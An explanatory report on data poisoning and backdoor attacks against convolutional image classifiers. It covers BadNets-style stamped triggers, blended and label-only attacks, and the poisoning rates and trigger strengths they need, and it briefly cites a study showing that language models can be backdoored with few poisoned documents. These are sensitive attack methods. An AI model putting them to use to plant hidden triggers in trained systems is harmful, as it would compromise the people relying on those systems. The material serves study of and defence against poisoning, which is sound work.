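# Data poisoning ("taint") attacks on convolutional neural networks and the defences against them

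## What is data poisoning of a convolutional network?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into classes, such as cats, trucks or stop signs. To train the network, engineers give it many images labelled with the correct class, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained network behaves as the attacker wants.

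The way people gather training examples gives attackers an opportunity. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) contrast ordinary computer security, which keeps outsiders away from a system, with dataset building, which often takes material from anonymous sources on the web. An attacker may be able to poison a dataset without access to the victim's computers, by leaving altered pictures where a collecting program will pick them up.

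### From pixels to a class

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels reaches the network as 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use such a picture to explain the first layer in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The layer applies a filter, a small block of weights, here 5 by 5 pixels and three colours deep. At each position the filter covers 75 of the picture's numbers. The network multiplies each of them by the matching weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The total is high where that patch of the picture matches the pattern in the filter. The filter fits into a row or column of 32 pixels in 28 places (32 − 5 + 1), so sliding it across the whole picture produces a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, called a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs. A layer with six filters produces six of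 these maps.

The network sets the negative values to zero and passes the stack of maps to the next layer, which processes it like a picture with six colour channels. Ten filters of 5 by 5 by 6 then produce ten maps of 24 by 24, and later layers repeat the process. Between these layers, pooling layers shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values. Training determines what the filters detect. In the first layer, they often detect edges at various angles and contrasts of colour, while deeper filters tend to respond to larger structures, such as eyes or letters.

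By a late layer, all that remains of the picture is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, its feature vector. Pictures that the network treats as alike have feature vectors that lie close together in feature space, the space of all such lists. The last layer, the classifier, turns the feature vector into one score $z_k$ for each of the $C$ classes by taking weighted sums, and a formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

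$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition from about 2012 to 2020, according to Li and colleagues. Transformers, a design adapted from language processing, have since overtaken them, but much of the research on poisoning has focused on convolutional networks.

### Why the data set the weights

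Take a training set of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and write $\theta$ for all the weights together. The loss $L$ is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer, usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models*, a Chinese-language review in the *Journal of Radars*, write the training objective as the mean loss:

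$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Engineers want to minimise the expected loss over every image the network might be given. They cannot collect all those images, so they minimise the mean loss over the $N$ images they have. This approximation is sound only if those images are a representative sample, and poisoning makes them unrepresentative.

Training lowers the mean in many small steps. At each step the procedure works out, for a batch of examples, which change of the weights would reduce each example's loss, averages those changes and moves the weights a little way along the average. No term in the sum records who supplied an example or whether its label is true. If an attacker supplied $m$ of the $N$ examples, the objective is

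$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \sum_{\text{poison}} L\right)$$

and the attacker wrote the second sum. The weights that come out are a compromise between the two.

The poison's influence on training can be much larger than its share of the data. With the loss above, an example's pull on the score of its labelled class is $1 - p$, so examples that the network already fits well have little pull. Suppose 500 images in a set of 50,000 are poisoned, and the network gives probability 0.99 to the label of every clean image but only 0.01 to the label of every poisoned one. The clean images then have a total pull of 49,500 × 0.01 = 495, and the poisoned images have the same total, 500 × 0.99 = 495. These numbers are idealised, and real pulls act on different scores and partly cancel. Still, once a network has fitted the clean images, most of the remaining error may come from the poisoned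 ones.

Sun and colleagues describe the damage as a shift of the decision boundary, the surface that separates the images the network puts in one class from those it puts in another. The shift leaves an unaltered test image on the wrong side.

For the attacker, then, the task is one optimisation wrapped around another. Goldblum and colleagues give it this form for an attacker who wants a single image $x^t$ to land in a class $y^{adv}$:

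$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} L\big(F(x^t, \theta'), y^{adv}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(F(X_p \cup X_c, \theta), Y\big)$$

$F$ is the network. In the right-hand part, the victim trains it as usual, but on both clean images $X_c$ and poisoned images $X_p$, with labels $Y$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted alterations, for instance those too faint to notice. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network for every candidate poison, which is infeasible for a large network, so most practical attacks use shortcuts to avoid that much computation.

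### What attackers want and what they control

Data poisoning differs from a better-known attack, the adversarial example, which is an image with slight, calculated noise that makes a trained network misclassify it. The attacker changes only the image to be classified, not the training data or the weights. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Chinese universities, also distinguishes attacks at the test phase from attacks during training. Backdoor attacks involve both phases, since the attacker poisons the training set and later also alters the images to be misclassified. But adversarial noise exploits a weakness that an unpoisoned network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a pattern in advance and relies on training to give it an effect.

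In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by aim:

- An indiscriminate attack lowers the network's accuracy on test images in general.
- A targeted attack makes the network misclassify one chosen image, the target image, or a small chosen set. Nobody alters the target image itself. In a common version the poison consists of base images, pictures from another class that the attacker has modified, and the target ends up in their class.
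- A backdoor attack implants a rule: any image carrying a certain pattern or change, the trigger, goes to a target class of the attacker's choosing, while other images get their normal answers. BadNets, the standard example, stamps a small patch on training images and changes their labels.

A victim who tests the network before using it has a fair chance of noticing an indiscriminate attack, because such a test measures accuracy. The rest of this report covers targeted and backdoor attacks, which can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

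Poisoning attacks can also be dirty-label or clean-label. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned images have visibly false labels, such as a stop sign marked as a speed limit. Clean-label poison has labels that look right to a human checker, so the attacker has to rely on the pixels alone.

The weakest attacker only supplies data. The victim collects the poisoned images, chooses the network and trains it, either from random starting weights or by fine-tuning (adapting) a network that somebody else has already trained. A much stronger attacker runs the training itself, for example as a contractor for a customer who lacks the computing power. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* points out that this customer never learns what data the contractor used and can only check the delivered network's accuracy on held-back images. Other attackers skip the data altogether and edit the weights of a finished network.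 *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which flipping a single bit of a deployed network's weights was enough to implant a backdoor. Only the first of these attackers is a data poisoner in the strict sense, though many papers on "poisoning" also assume some control over training without saying so. The difference matters for defence because searching the training images cannot reveal an attack made elsewhere, such as in the weights.

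Attackers also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's data, network and training method. This assumption favours the attacker and is mainly useful for studying the worst case. An attacker without that knowledge usually trains a substitute network, called a surrogate model, builds the poison against it and hopes that the poison also works on the victim's network. Defenders differ in whether they can access the training set, control the training run or access the weights. Many defences also need a clean reference set, a small collection of images that the defender knows to be unpoisoned.

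### Datasets and measures

Most experiments use a few public image collections. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with 50,000 images for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 51,840 images of road signs in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues took these images from about ten hours of video filmed from a car (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). The most used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

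Authors report the amount of poison as a poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned images divided by $N$, so the same rate can mean very different numbers of images. A rate of 1% means 500 images on CIFAR-10 but about 12,800 on ImageNet, which is far more work for an attacker who plants them on the web. Some papers instead use "rate" for the share of a single class that is poisoned. If all 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images belong to one class, that rate is 10% rather than 1%.

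Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. If a poisoned CIFAR-10 network gets 9,300 of the 10,000 test images right, its clean accuracy is 93%. The useful comparison is with the same network trained without poison. A drop of half a percentage point would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs.

For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues define it over the whole test set, which inflates it slightly. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show aeroplanes. A network with no backdoor would score about 9 or 10% by recognising them. Many experimenters therefore leave out the images of the target class. If the network classifies 8,820 of the remaining 9,000 as aeroplanes when they carry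 the trigger, the attack success rate is 98%. In a targeted attack, each attempt has only one image to misclassify, so researchers repeat the whole procedure with different target images, and the success rate is the share of attempts that work.

Defences that look for poisoned images must also be judged by the share of the poison they catch and the share of clean images they flag by mistake. Even a small share of mistaken flags can mean losing many clean images. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones discards 2,475 of them, about five for every poisoned image in the set.

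### The words and the origin

"Taint" is a rare translation, since researchers writing in English nearly always use "poisoning". Chinese authors write 投毒攻击 ("attack by putting in poison") or 中毒攻击 (from the ordinary word for being poisoned), and they call a backdoor attack 后门攻击. Sun and colleagues use 投毒攻击, with 数据投毒 for data poisoning and 标注投毒 for label poisoning. They also describe the planted examples as 污染 ("polluted"), which a translator could easily turn into "tainted".

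The usual starting point for the technical literature is *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. A support vector machine is an older and simpler kind of classifier than a convolutional network, and it separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The researchers trained these classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell, for instance, a 7 from a 1. They took one image of a 7, labelled it 1, and changed its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of digits, updating the classifier after each step. The bottom stroke of the 7 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. In the runs they show, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than the false label alone caused.

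Others had attacked training data before Biggio and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues, whose work on the security of machine learning dates from 2006, and by 2008 Nelson and others had poisoned a spam filter. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the step-by-step method to neural networks, although Goldblum and colleagues note that they applied it only to a single-layer network. Both papers aimed to lower overall accuracy. Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could choose the planted image's label. They called this an important practical limitation, since in many systems a trusted person assigns the labels.

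## How do a stamped pattern and a false label create a backdoor?

The basic backdoor attack needs no optimisation, only a mark, a false label and the victim's ordinary training.

### One truck, step by step

Suppose an attacker controls 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10's training set. The attacker picks a trigger, here a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner, and a target class, "aeroplane". Stamping the trigger on a picture of a truck turns nine pixels white, which sets 27 of the picture's 3,072 colour values to 255. The attacker then changes the label from "truck" to "aeroplane", and stamps and relabels the other 499 images, which show frogs, cats, ships and so on.

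One formula covers this stamp and several other triggers:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot k$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the pattern, and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For the white square, $m$ is 1 on nine pixels and 0 everywhere else.

The victim now trains as usual. Partway through, the network may give the stamped truck a probability of 0.95 for "truck" and 0.01 for "aeroplane". Since its label is "aeroplane", its loss is −ln 0.01, about 4.6, against 0.05 for a clean truck with the same probabilities. Training adjusts the network to reduce that loss. A filter that responds to a white corner and raises the "aeroplane" score lowers the loss on all 500 poisoned images and barely raises it on the others. Shifting all trucks towards "aeroplane" would also lower the stamped truck's loss, but it would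 raise the loss on the nearly 5,000 clean trucks.

Once the network is in use, the attacker adds the square to a new photograph, of a frog for instance, and submits it. The network classifies the photograph as an aeroplane, but would classify it as a frog without the square.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made this method widely known in *BadNets*. Their attacker is a contractor who trains a customer's network. They began with MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original pictures.

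Gu and colleagues tested a single-pixel trigger on every pairing of a true digit with a false one, 90 attacks in all. The least successful attack, which made the network classify 1s as 5s, still worked on 99.91% of triggered images. In the longer 2019 version of the paper, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, the 90 networks' error on clean digits was 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for an honestly trained network, so a customer who measured accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. In another experiment, the trigger moved every digit up by one, so that a 3 was classified as a 4. The network had to use both the digit and the trigger to do this, and it still gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images.

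Gu and colleagues poisoned a large share of the training set in these attacks, at least 10% in every run they report and 33% or 50% in some. In some cases the training error did not settle until they changed the step size and the batch size. Making those changes requires control over training, which a contractor has but someone who only supplies images does not.

The second case study used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs and a larger convolutional network that finds signs in a street scene and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. As triggers, the researchers digitally pasted pictures about the size of a Post-it note onto stop signs, then labelled those signs as speed limits.

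| Trigger | Stop signs read as speed limits (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Yellow square | 90.3 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
| Bomb | 94.2 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| Flower | 93.7 | 90.2 | 84.7 |

Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell with every trigger, and by 12 points with the bomb, although the averages look harmless, especially for the square and the flower. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but a single photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

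They then tested whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. In this test, the user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs in five categories. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from an original without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor therefore survived in a weakened form. It made errors more likely, but retraining had removed any direct link between the trigger and a chosen class.

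The larger drop of 25% in the paper's abstract depends on an extra step. Before publishing the US network, the attackers multiplied the weights leading into its trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, an edit that can't be made by poisoning a dataset. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs, about 25 points below the honestly trained network, and to 68.3% on clean signs.

### Blended patterns and real glasses

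In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used face recognition to test whether an attacker who can only add training data could do as well. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. The dataset held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and a network trained on clean frames reached 97.83% accuracy.

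Instead of stamping a patch, they blended a pattern into the whole picture:

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,k$$

This is the earlier formula with the mask set to $a$ everywhere. At $a = 0.2$, an image pixel of brightness 200 blended with a pattern pixel of brightness 40 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 168. At that strength, a Hello Kitty cartoon shows through like a watermark, while random speckle is hard to notice.

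The attacker can blend the pattern faintly into the training images, which a reviewer might inspect, and more strongly into the images used to trigger the backdoor. Chen and colleagues added 115 training images with random speckle blended in at a strength of $a = 0.2$. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, at 97.82%. The attack success rate was 1.8% when they presented the pattern at a strength of 0.1, 53.7% at 0.2 and 97.4% at 0.5, so the highest rate depended on a trigger much more visible in use than in training.

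The 115 images are about 0.02% of the dataset, but they are all labelled as one person. The average person in the dataset has roughly 470 pictures, so the poisoned images would make up about a fifth of an average-sized class.

A person can't blend a speckle pattern into their own face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as the trigger. They pasted a digital picture of purple sunglasses onto faces, and 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%. When they blended the glasses faintly into the training images and showed them at full strength afterwards, 57 images were again enough for the purple sunglasses, but large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25%. The researchers suspect that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

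For a physical test, the researchers photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and reading glasses, each from five angles. They trained the model on photographs of four people, plus digitally edited images, and tested it on the fifth. With the sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked from every angle for two of the five people. For the other three, it failed on some photographs even with 200 poisoned images. The attack worked less well with the reading glasses.

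The paper's smallest attack needed five poisoned images and succeeded in all ten trials. The images were slightly noisy copies of one photograph, labelled with another person's name, and the test images were further noisy copies of the same photograph. This attack is much narrower than one using a pattern that has to work on any face, because the network only had to memorise one picture.

Both 2017 attacks are now used mainly as baselines. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, found that most of the defences easily removed the BadNets backdoor but were much less effective against Blending.

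### How much poison does it take?

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20% of the training set under fixed conditions. They stamped a 3-by-3 white square in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image and relabelled the image as class 0. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same numbers from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

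None of the models is a convolutional network. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) score each class with a weighted sum of the pixels, and the random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees. All figures below are percentages.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy at 5% / 10% / 20% | Attack success at 5% / 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 90.10 / 89.80 / 89.80 | 98.56 / 98.89 / 98.84 |
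| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 83.30 / 84.15 / 82.85 | 99.61 / 99.56 / 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.80 / 94.45 / 94.25 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 82.30 / 82.50 / 82.00 | 96.67 / 98.83 / 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 76.15 / 76.40 / 73.35 | 99.28 / 99.50 / 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 84.55 / 83.85 / 84.45 | 99.22 / 100 / 100 |

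Even a weighted sum of pixels can contain a backdoor. Large weights on nine corner pixels are enough, and they do little harm on clean MNIST digits because that corner is normally dark. Khan and Abusaqer also tested random false labels without a stamp. At a rate of 20%, these lowered logistic regression's accuracy on MNIST by 7 points, while the backdoor at the same rate lowered it by a quarter of a point. The stamped square lets the model fit the false labels without unlearning what the digits look like.

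The study used one random seed, so each row reflects a single draw of images and a single choice of which ones to poison. With 2,000 test images, the difference between 90.05% and 90.10% is one image. The SVM's accuracy on MNIST falls, rises and falls again as the poisoning rate increases, and without repeated runs nobody can separate the effect of the rate from chance. The high attack success rates are more reliable, since all 18 poisoned models exceeded 96%. But the attack is already close to its maximum success rate at 5% poisoning, so the study cannot show the rate below which it would fail.

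For convolutional networks, *BackdoorBench* is better evidence because it tests poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, attacks on undefended models mostly grew stronger as the rate rose. Its developers also report that results vary widely between repetitions, because each one poisons a different random selection of images. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the method of selecting the images made little difference at a rate of 10% but mattered at 1%, so a single run at a low rate is weak evidence.

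### Changing only the labels

A dishonest annotator may be unable to alter images. In a label-only attack, the attacker changes only the labels of the training images.

FLIP, a method by Jha, Hayase and Oh, creates a backdoor by changing only the training labels. The attacker first carries out an ordinary stamped-trigger attack in private and records how the weights move during training. The attacker then searches for false labels on clean images that would push the weights along the same path. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, re-ran FLIP on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 changed labels, 3% of the training set. The trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. Their network sent 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen source class to the target class, although no training image had contained the wave. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.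 With a second trigger, a small corner patch, Dey and Islam did not reproduce the published success rate of 99.9% and got 32.4% in a single run.

The false labels also cluster in one class. In an attack meant to make the network classify trucks as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels were on trucks, about a quarter of that class.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, reversed the usual order. Rather than add a trigger to the images, they look for a feature that some of the images already have. They train two networks together. A generator redraws an image in one of two versions, according to a switch $c$ that is 0 or 1, and a recogniser $Q$ has to tell which version it received. Its loss is

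$$L_{\text{info}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log Q\big(c \mid G(x,c)\big)$$

so the generator $G$ learns to make the two versions easy to tell apart. A third network penalises pictures that do not look like real ones, which keeps the difference within what occurs naturally. All three also receive the image's true class, to steer them towards a feature that has little to do with it. On colour photographs they mostly settled on a difference in colour.

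The attacker then runs $Q$ over the real training images and gives the highest-scoring ones the target label. To use the backdoor later, the attacker passes a new image through the generator with $c = 1$, which strengthens the feature.

With false labels on 1% of CIFAR-10's non-target images, the attack success rate was 100%. At 0.1%, or about 45 labels, it was 98.5%. For 0.5%, the paper reports 97.9% in its introduction but 100% in a results table. The attack was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with rates of 96.7% at 1% and 45.9% at 0.1%. Accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point. Some loss is hard to avoid because a few clean test images also have the feature and are misclassified as the target class. The choice of feature also matters. When the researchers instead relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was only 42.9%.

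This attack requires more work than using a sticker, because the generator needs the true class of each picture it alters and the attacker has to process the picture digitally before it reaches the network. However, it may transfer to other networks better than FLIP does. Xu and colleagues report success rates above 90% on all four designs they tried, while FLIP's success rate was 3.4% on a transformer when the attacker had prepared the labels with a convolutional network. Dey and Islam, however, cite FLIP's own experiments as evidence that the attacker's network and the victim's need not match.

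### What a human checker can see

All these attacks are dirty-label, meaning that the poisoned images have false labels. The label "aeroplane" on a picture of a truck is wrong whether or not the picture has a white square in the corner. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) points out that the picture and its label still disagree when the trigger is fainter.

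The risk that a false label exposes the attack depends on who looks at the data. The customer in BadNets never sees the training set. In a set of faces, a reviewer who has never met either person can spot a false name only by comparing photographs. Anyone can tell a truck from a deer, so detection there depends on how many images the reviewer checks. If a share $r$ of the set is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ images contains at least one poisoned image with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing one. At the 0.02% rate of Chen and colleagues' speckle attack, that chance falls to about 6%, and reaching 95% would take around 15,000 images.

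One wrong label could be an honest mistake, but several pictures with the same square and the same wrong label would be much harder to explain that way. An attacker who expects a careful review therefore needs clean-label poison.

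## Why does a network learn the trigger so easily?

Training favours whatever lowers the loss on many images at once. The aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 differ in shape, colour, angle and background, so a network needs many filters to recognise them, and each filter helps with only some of the pictures. The stamped white square looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the label "aeroplane", so a single filter that detects it can lower the loss on all of them.

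This explains why a backdoor is possible, but not how many poisoned images the attacker needs, how strong the trigger has to be, or why the network still handles clean images correctly. To answer those questions, researchers study simplified networks whose training they can analyse mathematically.

### Which does the network learn first?

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) worked out how a two-layer convolutional network trains on dirty-label poison. Their artificial images belong to two classes, +1 and −1. Each image has $P$ patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch holds a natural feature, drawn at random from $K$ possible features $u_1, \dots, u_K$. It appears as $u_k$ in class +1 and as $-u_k$ in class −1. Another patch holds strong random noise, and the rest hold weaker noise. The attacker overwrites a background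 patch with the trigger $v$ in some images from one class and switches their labels, much as in BadNets.

The network has $C$ filters $w_c$ and computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\phi\big(\langle w_c, x^p\rangle\big)$$

The angle brackets stand for the usual filter operation, a weighted sum. The sign of $F$ gives the class. The function $\phi(z)$ is $z^3/3$ for small $z$ and linear for large $z$. Training changes only the filters.

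Because of the cube, a filter that already responds slightly to a pattern learns it faster. Write $g$ for a filter's response to the trigger, $n_p$ for the number of poisoned images among $n$, and $\|v\|$ for the trigger's strength. Early in training, leaving out constants,

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \frac{n_p}{n}\,\|v\|^2\, g^2$$

The response starts near $\sigma_0\|v\|$, where $\sigma_0$ is the typical size of the random starting weights. Solving the equation shows that the response becomes large after a time of about $n/(n_p\,\sigma_0\|v\|^3)$. A natural feature has strength 1 and appears in about $n/K$ images, so the same calculation gives it a time of about $K/\sigma_0$. Dividing the feature's time by the trigger's gives

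$$\frac{T_{\text{feature}}}{T_{\text{trigger}}} \approx \frac{n_p}{n}\,K\,\|v\|^3$$

Li and Liu compare training to a race between the trigger and the natural features. Suppose the training set has 10,000 images and 100 natural features, so each feature appears in about 100 images. With 300 poisoned images, 3% of the set, the trigger is three times as common as each feature. If it is also twice as strong, which contributes a factor of 8, the ratio is 3 × 8 = 24, and the network learns the trigger long before the features. A weaker trigger is enough when the natural features are more varied.

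Although the network learns the trigger first, the attack works only if its response to the trigger stays stronger than its response to the image's natural features. Those features still point to the true class, and the network's response to them keeps growing. The false labels keep that response from overtaking the response to the trigger, because if it did, the loss on the poisoned images would rise sharply and training would push the weights back.

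Li and Liu prove that the attack succeeds if $(n_p/n)\,K\,\|v\|^2$ is much larger than 1 and several other assumptions hold. With probability close to 1, the trained network then classifies clean images correctly and assigns triggered ones to the target class. The same network trained without poison does not respond to the trigger. The network learns the natural features in about the same time with or without poison, because only a tiny share of the images carry false labels.

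The theorem's assumptions are demanding, because the trigger must not overlap with any natural feature and $nP^2K$ must be much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. Taken literally, the second condition would require patches of well over 300 million numbers each for 2,000 training images with three patches per image and a single feature, whereas a whole CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism, but only experiments can show whether ordinary networks behave this way.

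Li and Liu trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, to distinguish the digits 0 and 5 in MNIST, and ResNet-18, a deeper network with 18 layers, to distinguish aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. They used the BadNets attack to poison 1% to 10% of the whole training set, in steps of one percentage point. The table gives the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack success rate exceeded 95% at the end of training, with the number of poisoned images in brackets.

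| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none up to 10% (200) | 4% (80) |
| 4,000 | 4% (160) | 3% (120) |
| 6,000 | 3% (180) | 3% (180) |
| 8,000 | 2% (160) | 2% (160) |
| 10,000 | 2% (200) | 1% (100) |

The share of poisoned images needed falls as the training set grows, but the number needed shows no clear trend. Li and Liu count the falling share as support for their theory. However, under their main condition, the required share would be the same at every set size if the number of features were fixed. The results don't contradict the theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition, but they don't follow from it either. Part of the effect may come from the training schedule, because the number of passes over the data was fixed and a larger set therefore meant more training steps. Small differences in the table mean little, since two runs with the same settings (6,000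 MNIST images and 3% poison) reached 95.5% and 94.1%.

Trigger strength had a sharper effect. Li and Liu used 6,000 images and a rate of 10%, and blended the trigger patch into the images at different strengths. At 25% strength, the attack success rate was 0.6% on MNIST and 87.9% on CIFAR-10. At 50%, it was about 99% on MNIST and about 99.9% on CIFAR-10. Photographs probably contain more varied features than digits, so the gap at 25% fits the theory, but the two tests also used different networks.

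### How strong must the trigger be?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdooring language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters took nearly the same number of poisoned documents however large the training set was. Seddik and Seddik (2026) started from this result in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* and asked how an attacker can trade the amount of poison against the visibility of the trigger. Their *budget curve* $\alpha(\pi; a)$ is the smallest trigger strength $\alpha$ that gives an attack success rate of at least $a$ when a share $\pi$ of the source class is poisoned. The source class is half of the data here, so $\pi$ = 1% means 0.5% of the whole set.

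In place of images, the model has two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. The attacker shifts a share of the source class by $\alpha$ in a trigger direction $v$ and relabels those points. A single artificial neuron then learns to separate the classes:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

With fixed features, $\beta$ is zero and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. This models a network whose filters hardly change during training. With learned features, training aligns the direction $u$ with the trigger and also sets $\beta$.

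In the linear case, the poison tilts $w$ against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered input lies $\alpha$ further along that direction, so its score moves by about $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. To keep the attack equally successful with less poison, the attacker has to hold $\pi\alpha^2$ constant:

$$\alpha_{\text{fixed}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

With learned features, the poison makes $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term then multiplies this by another $\alpha^2$ for a triggered input, so the score moves by about $\pi\alpha^4$ and

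$$\alpha_{\text{learned}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If the attacker has 100 times fewer poisoned images, the trigger must be $\sqrt{100}$ = 10 times stronger with fixed features but only $100^{1/4}$ ≈ 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. Seddik and Seddik's limiting formulas also give absolute strengths, measured here in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction. For a 90% attack success rate against a classifier with 93% clean accuracy, the attacker needs a strength of about 25 with fixed features and 6 with learned ones when 1% of the source class is poisoned. When 0.01% is poisoned, the figures are about 251 and 19.

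A shift of a given size has more effect in a direction where clean images hardly vary, such as the brightness of a corner pixel that is always dark in MNIST. This follows from Seddik and Seddik's formula, which divides by the natural variation, although they write that directions with large variation are easier for the attacker to use.

They also chose the learned direction by hand, picking the one that responds most to the trigger. To check this choice, they trained all the neuron's parameters together with 10% of the source class poisoned. The direction learned in training reached 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at strength 4 and 64% at strength 16. The resulting attack success rates were within 3 points of the best possible, so choosing the direction by hand had little effect on the attack success rate in this model.

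### Why clean accuracy barely moves

In the same model, a little poison shifts the decision boundary slightly towards the source class. Some clean source inputs become misclassified, but about as many previously misclassified target inputs are now classified correctly. The two changes nearly cancel in the average accuracy, leaving an effect proportional to $\pi^2$. With 1% of the source class poisoned and a clean accuracy of 93%, the source class loses about 0.28 percentage points of accuracy, or about three of the 1,000 images in a CIFAR-10 test class, and the target class gains the same amount.

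Real networks do not fit this model exactly. In the BadNets experiment with road signs, accuracy fell on clean signs from the target class, whereas the model predicts a small gain.

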